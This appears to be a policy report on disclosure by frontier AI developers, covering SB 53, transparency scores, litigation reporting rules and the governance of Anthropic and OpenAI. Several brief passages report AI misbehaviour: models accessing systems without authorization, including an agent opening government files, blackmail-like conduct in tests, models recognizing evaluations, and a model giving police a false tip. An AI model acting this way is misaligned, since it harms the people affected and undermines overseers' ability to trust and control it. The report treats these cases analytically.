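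None of the three sets of rules is designed to warn the victim. California officials may forward an incident report to state bodies or the US federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments or hacked companies. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly place the duty on the organization that holds the data, which may not know that a model gained access to it. The SEC's rapid-notice requirement for cyberattacks covers attacks on the reporting company's own systems, so Anthropic's listing would not have closed the gap. A duty to report any unauthorized access by a model and to notify the system's owner would have covered both cases without requiring anyone to estimate a catastrophic risk.

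### How much developers publish

The broadest measure of what developers publish is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns a point for disclosing the information, even if it is unflattering.

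The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. New questions and low-scoring new companies explain part of the latest fall, but companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 also did worse. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. IBM had the highest score, 95, while Anthropic scored 46 and xAI 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and what happens after release.

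These scores do not show that a stock listing makes a developer more open about its models. The five listed companies averaged 46 points and the eight private ones 37, but without IBM the listed average falls to 34. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an older comparison by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had suggested a link. It scored seven models on 21 measures, and the listed companies Meta and Google came out well ahead of the privately held OpenAI and xAI. The models it covered, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5, are now obsolete, and Meta's later fall suggests that its openness reflected its strategy at the time.

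ARI also noted that documentation goes out of date when developers update a model without explaining the changes. For example, Anthropic released a much better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and people began calling it Claude 3.6 to tell the two apart. SB 53 now requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer's own framework defines when a change is substantial.

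There is still little evidence on compliance with SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own unintended goals. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a developer can reduce its legal risk by writing a vague one.

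### What Anthropic's prospectus added

Anthropic had published a great deal about safety before it filed publicly. With each model release, it issues a system card describing the model's abilities and test results. In 2026, it also published a Risk Report of more than 100 pages, which assessed how much catastrophic risk its systems posed given their abilities and safeguards. The prospectus was written for potential investors, so it focuses on how these dangers could affect the business.

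The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of candor. Xataka points out that companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over one they were warned about.

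Many of the passages in Anthropic's prospectus that attracted headlines repeated earlier disclosures. Anthropic wrote that models had shown behavior "resembling blackmail", but it had already described a test showing such behavior in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It also wrote that models may recognize when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can prove. It had discussed that problem in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published four months after the Opus 4 card. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the prospectus also cites a Chinese state-sponsored group's attempt to use Claude against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic had announced that attempt in November 2025.

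The statements about commercial consequences added more information. Anthropic warned that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, Xataka reports. It told investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also acknowledged that it might accidentally disable its own safeguards and that its checks on customers depend on how they get access, NDTV Profit reports. An outside director could question management about each admission, for example by asking how many customers reach the most capable models through the channel with the weakest checks.

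Other passages could apply to almost any developer. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had circumvented them. This disclosure would have been useful if it had included how often this happened, with which model and how long the company took to notice. The warning that a problem "could adversely affect our business" appears throughout, with no indication of how likely the problem is.

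Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. His point about the wording is fair, since the prospectus attributes the fear of catastrophe to "concerns" raised inside and outside the company and gives no estimate of its likelihood. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is one employee's estimate, not the company's, but a shareholder would probably want to know how widely the staff share it.

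*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic added text on AI safety in the first amendment to its Form S-1 on 2 November. Investors can sue over a prospectus, so its safety claims carry more legal weight than those in a blog post, but the SEC does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

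Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. Anthropic's Risk Report already provides part of this, but it covers only a small number of catastrophic risks. It would leave out most of the effects on mental health and thinking skills, which, according to The New Republic, Anthropic told investors "are not yet fully understood".

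### What the industry proposes

Two months before California passed SB 53, Anthropic set out its preferred rules in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic wanted flexible standards because testing methods can become outdated within months, and it wanted the law to require disclosures that developers could otherwise stop making.

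Anthropic suggested that the rules could apply to developers with about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. The spending test would cover a well-funded developer with no revenue, which SB 53's revenue test does not. The proposal was otherwise weaker than the law, because its minimum standards did not include incident reporting or confidential reports on internal use. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when the bill contained both requirements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

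The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants developers to disclose much less. *AI Model Facts*, which Perault wrote for the firm, proposes a short fact sheet listing items such as the release date, the training data's cutoff date, supported languages and results on standard benchmarks. Perault argues that penalties for errors make disclosure expensive, and that small companies suffer most because they have few lawyers. He also doubts that the US Constitution allows the government to demand speculative statements about future harm. The firm has a financial interest in the question because it led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

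His concern about small companies is reasonable for laws that cover every AI business, but it is a weak objection to SB 53. A startup that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has probably spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, and if its revenue is below $500 million, it only has to publish a list of facts much like his. The fact sheet would help a customer choose a model, but it wouldn't cover dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards or incidents.

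Neither proposal would make developers' safety tests comparable. ARI found that developers chose different benchmarks, often dropped those their models had mastered, and left out details such as how they worded the questions. ARI called for standardized tests that others could repeat. SB 53 requires summaries of test results but no common format, so readers cannot tell whether a model with better results is safer or was given an easier test.

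Smaller incidents would also go unreported under both proposals. ABC News reports that Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation on 18 July 2026. A false tip can send detectives after an innocent person, but it falls far below SB 53's threshold. The police made this case public, but if only the developer knew that a similar tip had misled detectives, California law would not normally require it to tell them.

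## What should be disclosed about lawsuits and investigations?

People harmed by a model can sue its developer, and their lawsuits sometimes reveal problems that safety laws don't require the developer to report. A private developer doesn't have to tell the public about these cases, so outsiders rely on court files, plaintiffs and the press.

### What a reporting company must say

Item 103 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the descriptive parts of company filings, requires a company to describe any material pending lawsuit that is not routine for its business. The company must name the court and the main parties, and give the starting date, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. It must also describe any case it knows a government authority is planning to bring. The rule usually does not cover an investigation if the authority is not yet planning a case.

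Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 17 CFR 229.103*, the company may leave out two kinds of case. One is a claim for negligence or similar wrongs, if the business ordinarily leads to such claims and this one is not unusual. The other is a case mainly about damages, if the amount involved, excluding interest and costs, is no more than 10% of the company's current assets. Current assets are cash and anything the company expects to turn into cash within a year. Cases that raise largely the same issues count together toward the 10% limit. The SEC's 2020 *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* reorganized the rule but kept both exceptions.

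Separately, ASC 450, the American accounting standard on uncertain losses, requires a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe the case in the notes to its accounts and either estimate the loss or state that it cannot. It can usually leave out a remote loss. These rules apply only to material amounts.

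A financial auditor checks these judgments by writing to the company's lawyers. Management lists the claims it knows about and asks the lawyers to tell the auditor how each case stands, what it might cost and whether the list is complete. The lawyers answer cautiously, because a frank assessment could lose its legal privilege and be obtained by the other side. Under a policy that the American Bar Association adopted in 1975, they generally predict an outcome only when a loss looks probable or remote. For the cases in between, which are often the important ones, the auditor may get little more than a description. If the lawyers refuse to answer, the auditor may be unable to give a clean opinion.

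A private company's auditor sends similar letters, but any notes on lawsuits appear only in the company's unpublished accounts. OpenAI's confidential draft prospectus should contain a section on lawsuits, but the public cannot read it yet.

### A cut-off of more than $13 billion

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its current assets also included items such as unpaid customer bills, so 10% of its current assets was at least $13.18 billion. The $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books is about a ninth of that.

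If Anthropic had been a reporting company before it settled the authors' lawsuit, it would probably still have had to describe the case. The exception depends on the amount at stake in the pending case, and damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to pay $1.5 bn to settle authors' lawsuit*.

The known sums in similar cases add up to about a third of the cut-off. More than 100 authors who had opted out of the settlement sued in June 2026 over nearly 500 works, according to a press release on EIN Presswire (2026). The legal news service MLex reports that they want up to $150,000 per work, which would total about $75 million. Music publishers are claiming $3 billion, according to PPC Land. With the $1.2 billion that Anthropic still owed under the settlement in June, the total is about $4.3 billion. Other plaintiffs have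 not named a sum.

The cut-off also rises whenever a company raises money. A company with $10 billion in current assets could not use this exception to leave out a $1.5 billion claim, but it could leave out the same claim if investors gave it another $10 billion.

If bereaved families sued Anthropic for $50 million each, it would take 264 suits to exceed $13.18 billion. Other rules would probably force the company to disclose something long before then. *Corporate Litigation Reporting Obligations* (Stern, Rugani and Fine, 2021) also covers the rules on risk factors and on management's discussion of results. That many deaths would alarm customers and regulators enough to matter to investors, but five or ten deaths might not. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Moran, so a $10 million payment to a family would cost it 0.0005% of its value.

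The exception for ordinary negligence claims could leave more lawsuits undisclosed as injuries become more common. SEC staff guidance in PwC's *Section 205 Item 103* gives the example of a bank suing to collect a debt. Debt collection is normal for a bank, but the bank must disclose the case if the debt is unusually large. A chatbot company that faces injury suits every month could likewise argue that these suits are a normal part of its business and disclose only the largest.

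Item 103 already treats pollution more strictly. When a government authority is a party to an environmental case, a company must generally disclose it unless the company reasonably expects a penalty below $300,000. In 2020, the SEC raised that figure from $100,000, according to the legal-education organization PLI. A company may choose a higher threshold, up to the lower of $1 million or 1% of current assets, as FindLaw's *(Item 103) Legal proceedings* sets out. Anthropic would therefore have to disclose a pollution case in which it expected a $2 million fine, but could use the 10% exception to leave out a $10 billion injury claim. The SEC could set a similarly low threshold for deaths and serious injuries, although investors would have less use for that information than the public.

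### What Anthropic's prospectus listed

Anthropic disclosed much more than the 10% rule required. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that the prospectus covered the settlement with authors, suits by authors who had opted out of it, the music publishers' claims and four copyright cases in Canada. It also covered a suit by Reddit, which a court had narrowed in September to claims of breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition.

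Most of these cases were already in public court files. The prospectus added that Anthropic had paid $300 million of the settlement in 2025 and recorded the other $1.2 billion as a debt due within a year. It also disclosed matters that might never have reached a court, such as demands from other copyright owners that Anthropic remove their work from its training data, and a compulsory Federal Trade Commission (FTC) request for information. It did not estimate the total cost of the unresolved cases.

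An outside director would want that estimate, even a rough one, along with the lawyers' reasons for it. The director would also want to know who is personally at risk. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have sued the company, chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Benjamin Mann, according to Fortune (2026). Executives who are sued personally have a personal interest in the terms of any settlement, so the independent directors should review it.

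Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Financial tests are poorly suited to this case. If such plaintiffs mainly want a court order rather than damages, the 10% exception does not apply, and the company has to decide whether the case is material.

### What outsiders learn from the courts

Court records can alert people to claims they did not know they had. Music publishers were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics when a July 2025 order in the authors' case described how the company had downloaded books from a pirate library. The publishers told their own court that they had learned of the copying only from that order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). The library also held sheet music, and the publishers filed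 a separate suit in January 2026.

The plaintiffs' complaint quotes Anthropic's internal messages. According to PPC Land, the complaint says Amodei said the company could have bought the works in many places but wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Plaintiffs choose the most damaging lines, so a complaint gives an incomplete picture of what a company knew. But a developer would hardly have volunteered these messages in a safety report.

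Musk v. OpenAI made the company's early history public in the same way. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The evidence included emails between the founders, Greg Brockman's private diary and sworn testimony from Ilya Sutskever, some of it about the board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. Brockman had written in 2017 that it would be wrong to convert the organization without Musk. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises, but the public can still read the evidence. Most of it concerns money and control, the issues in the case, and it would be much less useful to someone who wanted to know how OpenAI tests its models.

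The suits over deaths reveal more about the products. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Whoever is right, the complaint pointed to a kind of record that outsiders had not known to ask for. A regulator could ask how many other users had triggered as many flags and how the company responded.

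### What stays hidden

Most evidence the two sides exchange before trial never becomes public. A protective order usually forbids them to share anything that either side has marked confidential. A party that files such a document with the court can ask the judge to seal it. Federal courts in California generally require compelling reasons to seal documents that bear on the central issues of a case, and accept weaker reasons for those attached to minor motions. OpenAI filed the full record of Raine's chats under seal, which protected the dead teenager's privacy but left the public with only the excerpts each side selected.

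An early settlement can keep even more information from the public. Anthropic and the authors suing it announced their settlement shortly before evidence gathering was due to end, according to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026). The trial planned for December 2025, where executives might have testified in open court, never took place.

The public can read the terms of that deal because it settled a class action, which needs a judge's approval. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026) is on file, including the definition of who can claim. Individual settlements usually stay private. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits from families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, some of whose children had died. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what the families received or whether the companies promised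 to change anything.

Developers can also pay for licenses before anyone sues. OpenAI and others signed licensing deals with publishers partly to avoid litigation, while Anthropic had not disclosed any such deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

Arbitration clauses keep some disputes out of court. A user who accepts one agrees to take any claim to a private arbitrator, normally without a public hearing, and often gives up the right to join a class action. OpenAI's standard terms for American consumers have included both an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. A mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms that her son had accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. California requires arbitration firms to publish basic data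 on consumer cases, such as the company's name and the result, but not the evidence.

### Two laws that count injuries instead of money

Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three lawsuits over death or grievous injury from one model of a product end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff. All three must end within the same fixed two-year period. Because settlements count, a company can't avoid the duty by settling privately. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report. It need not reveal how much it paid, and the Commission must keep the report confidential.

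Applied to chatbots, this rule might already have required a report from Character.AI, depending on how many of its settlements were final and how serious the non-fatal injuries were. OpenAI could face dozens of pending suits without having to report, because only finished cases count. It is also doubtful that the Act covers software on its own. Anthropic told investors that the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Even if they are products, a developer that replaces its model every few months could argue that each version starts a new count. A chatbot rule should count by product name, such as ChatGPT, and record the version separately.

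Car makers have to report much earlier. After tire failures on Ford Explorers killed more than 200 people, Congress passed a law in 2000 that led to quarterly early-warning reports. Larger manufacturers tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about each claim or notice alleging that a defect in a vehicle caused a death or injury, whether or not anyone has sued. They also send totals for property damage, complaints and warranty repairs. NHTSA publishes the data on deaths and injuries but keeps some of the rest confidential.

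A developer under such a rule would report every letter from a family that blamed its chatbot for a death, with the date, the product and the type of harm. The rule would cover disputes that end in arbitration or a private settlement, regardless of the company's wealth. It suits chatbots better than section 37 does, because a regulator could notice a pattern while the model was still in use. The rule would work only if companies kept proper records. Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims over about eleven years, and paid a $70 million penalty in 2015.

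Developers should report user numbers alongside claims, so that a regulator can compare products and investigate those with unusually many claims per user. A family's claim does not prove that the product contributed to a death. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 90,000 in every billion people would die by suicide annually even if chatbots had no effect.

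California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, seems to be the closest legislators have come to this approach. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts. These reports will give some idea of how often users appear to be in danger, but not how many of those users later died or how many families asked the company for an explanation. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make it easier to sue developers over harmful products but would not require them to report how many injury claims they had settled.

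## What should be public about who controls the company?

Reports of injuries and failed tests are useful only if someone who receives them can act on them. Outsiders need to know who can do so at a private developer and, above all, who can overrule a decision about safety. To work this out, they need the company's charter, the votes attached to each class of shares, and the rules for appointing and removing directors. Investors may also hold contractual vetoes, and executives may own stakes in companies that do business with the developer.

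### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 separates ownership from control more thoroughly than most.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
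| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to protect the company's public purpose. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the directors it elects, replacing them first if necessary.

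The founders' single Class F share decides who fills the other board seats. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that a majority of the seven founders in Founder LLC directs its vote, so four people can decide. Each founder also held between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price, the seven stakes together were worth about $141 billion, or a little over 9% of a company valued at roughly $1.5 trillion, and they came with more than half the votes.

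Each founder who stays has one vote in Founder LLC, so if two left, three of the remaining five could direct the Class F share. Once most of the founders have gone, the share disappears and the board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. A hostile buyer could then replace only about a third of the board in any one year.

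Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell.

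### What was public before the filing

Anthropic named the trust's first five trustees in a 2023 post, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and explained that they would eventually elect most of the company's board. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust added that the trust's share of board seats would rise from one in five to three in five, and that it would get advance notice of certain major decisions.

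Neither account gave the size of the stockholder majority that could change the trust against the trustees' wishes. In 2024, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ordered the company's charter from the State of Delaware, which sells copies to anyone, and summarized it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the trust provisions required both a set level of stockholder approval and the approval of at least 75% of the board.

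One milestone in Anthropic's charter depended on the board deciding that the company had raised $6 billion, and readers could not tell from the charter whether the board had made that decision. In 2026, people on an online forum were still trying to work out which directors the trust had chosen, using announcements and a LinkedIn post.

The founders' voting power was the biggest surprise. Before the filing, PitchBook listed founder control and the future of the trust among the open questions the prospectus would have to answer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recounts that the public learned of Founder LLC in September only because Reuters saw a draft. Customers and officials had no right to learn about it until Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public.

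### How independent is the trust?

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. But Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the 2023 post set one-year terms, so trustees needed their colleagues' support every year to stay on.

By July 2026, the trust had four members: global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke (Asianet Newsable, *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). None is a technical AI researcher, whereas the first five members included Paul Christiano, who founded a safety research center. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for general good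 governance rather than AI safety.

The main dispute is about who can overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School regards the stockholders' power as the arrangement's main strength. In a paper with Idan Reiter, he argues that guardians nobody can remove may damage both the company and its mission (described in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

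When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but took him back after nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Fried thinks Anthropic's trustees will avoid such fights because they know investors can remove them.

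Fried made this argument in June, before Anthropic disclosed the Class F share. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trustees have to worry less about outside investors and more about the managers they are supposed to oversee. Employees might refuse to side with the founders against a trust that was defending safety, but many own shares, and OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023.

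Published voting rules also don't show how people use their power. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety attacked that change in a statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A useful disclosure would include who approved the change and whether any director or trustee objected.

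### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In 2024, it planned to remove the subsidiary from the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, as it acknowledged in a letter to the California office (OpenAI, 2025).

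OpenAI completed a different reorganization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

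The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a company director but can attend all the company's board meetings. He receives the information the directors regularly get, plus any additional information they receive about safety.

The undertakings to California are in a signed memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) has published. The Foundation must give the attorney general "at least 21 days' prior written notice" before it agrees to any of the following:

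- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include "all material facts", and California can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give "advance notice" of "any material changes" to the authority of the safety committee (SSC), but the memorandum does not set a number of days. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Before these meetings, OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".

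Delaware's published conditions are shorter. Its attorney general will receive "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

These duties mostly cover changes to the structure. The California memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the attorney general when the safety committee delays a model, or when managers and the committee disagree. It doesn't mention incidents such as the one in which an OpenAI agent opened Australian government files. Officials could ask about such events at a quarterly meeting, but they would have to know what to ask. They also don't have to publish what they learn. The company only has to give the public a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year.

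Critics doubt that the nonprofit's control is real. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever its formal structure. Gioino reports that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission from the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

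Fried expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for changes if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. California could refuse, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

### Why the attorneys general could bargain

The California and Delaware attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because its nonprofit held charitable assets. Under California law, the attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, according to its stated mission.

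The attorneys general have no similar power over a developer that started as an ordinary business. They can sue it for fraud or for breaking consumer law, but they can't demand notice before its founders take control of the votes. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, unlike OpenAI, have no charity above them for officials to protect.

Becoming a public benefit corporation adds little public information. Delaware requires such a company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and an assessment of the results. The company can choose its own standards, and it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

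Stockholders who believe the directors have ignored the public purpose can sue, but in a private company they must own at least 2% of the shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, that stake would be worth about $25 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Customers and the general public cannot bring this kind of suit.

A company can give up its benefit status without outsiders noticing. xAI gave up its status in 2024, and the change became widely known only in 2025.

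Nonprofits disclose more, since most file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It lists the directors, the highest-paid staff and certain deals with insiders, and describes the mission. Willison used these returns to follow changes in OpenAI's mission statement, and noted that Anthropic doesn't have to file them because it is not a nonprofit. But with an extension, a nonprofit can file more than ten months after its financial year ends. The OpenAI Foundation's return also doesn't include full accounts for the company the foundation controls.

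### Charters, conflicts and owners

The easiest reform would be to require every large developer to post its current charter online, along with any trust or investor agreement that affects who appoints directors or approves a release. Delaware already sells copies of the charter, so publishing it would reveal no secrets. Investor agreements are more sensitive because they contain prices and technical terms, but the developer could redact those. Some terms in these agreements matter as much as voting rights. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 reorganization, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a verified breakthrough to human-level AI, whichever came first.

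A conflict register would list the outside interests of directors and senior executives. Reporting companies must already disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest. The case for extending this rule to private developers is strong, because their executives often invest in other technology companies. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman co-founded. OpenAI announced the investment but could have kept it private. It promised the California Department of Justice "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but not a public list of conflicts.

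Such a register could be limited to executives' stakes in suppliers, customers, competitors and companies in which the developer invests, and the names of those who approved each deal. Outside directors could see executives' full holdings in confidence.

Ownership filings need the most careful design. The federal Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a confidential register of company owners, but it exempted most large operating companies, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies. New York will collect some ownership information when large developers register under the RAISE Act. If the state's form covers only financial stakes, a private developer with Anthropic's structure could leave out the two shares that matter most for control, because neither pays its holder anything.

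Britain's public register of people with significant control avoids this problem. It covers private companies, and its tests include holding more than 25% of the votes or having the right to appoint a majority of the board. Founder LLC would meet the first test, while Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation would meet the second. An American version for frontier developers could use the same tests and require an update within days of any change. Such a register would have revealed the founders' plan soon after it took effect, whether or not Anthropic went public.

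## What can an outside director demand to see?

A developer's voting rules show who can stop a dangerous release, but directors with that power can use it only if they hear about the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors a stronger right to company information than almost anyone else has. But OpenAI's former directors say they learned of important decisions late or by accident.

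### A director's right to the records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. At an AI developer, the right should cover test logs, incident reports and the safety staff's messages to management.

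Delaware judges read a director's right to information broadly. In March 2013, Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, asked what the company was planning and was told that nothing was planned. Days later, he received more than 450 pages of documents about a major deal, which the board approved the next afternoon. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, called the right "essentially unfettered" and ruled that the company could not withhold its lawyers' advice from one director while sharing it with the others.

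Laster recognized some limits on a director's access to legal advice. A director can agree in advance to see less. The board can openly form a committee with its own lawyers, whose advice the committee can keep to itself. Once a director and the company are clearly opponents, the company can also withhold its lawyers' advice about the dispute. In a later case involving the broadcaster CBS, the court granted most of a director's request but protected a special committee's talks with its lawyers, according to National Law Review.

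A company can't refuse a director's request for records merely because it fears a leak, but concrete evidence of misuse may be enough. In 2016, a court turned down a director who wanted records to compete with the company or harm it, a decision that JD Supra's *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services Inc* calls almost unprecedented. This exception could matter at an AI developer if a director also had a stake in a rival.

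Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, so they don't have to check everything themselves. Few people would join an AI developer's board without this protection, because few could test a model on their own. But it also makes directors comfortable accepting a manager's assurance that a model passed its safety review.

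The protection does not cover directors who blindly trust what they are told. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied it to directors who had approved a merger after a 20-minute talk by a chief executive who barely knew the terms.

### What stockholders and investors can see

| | Director | Stockholder | Investor with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Nearly all company records, usually including legal advice to the board | A fixed list, including the charter, minutes, papers behind board decisions and three years of annual accounts | Those listed in the contract, usually accounts and budgets |
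| Main condition | A purpose related to the director's job | A proper purpose, and records specifically related to it | Usually a minimum shareholding and a promise of confidentiality |
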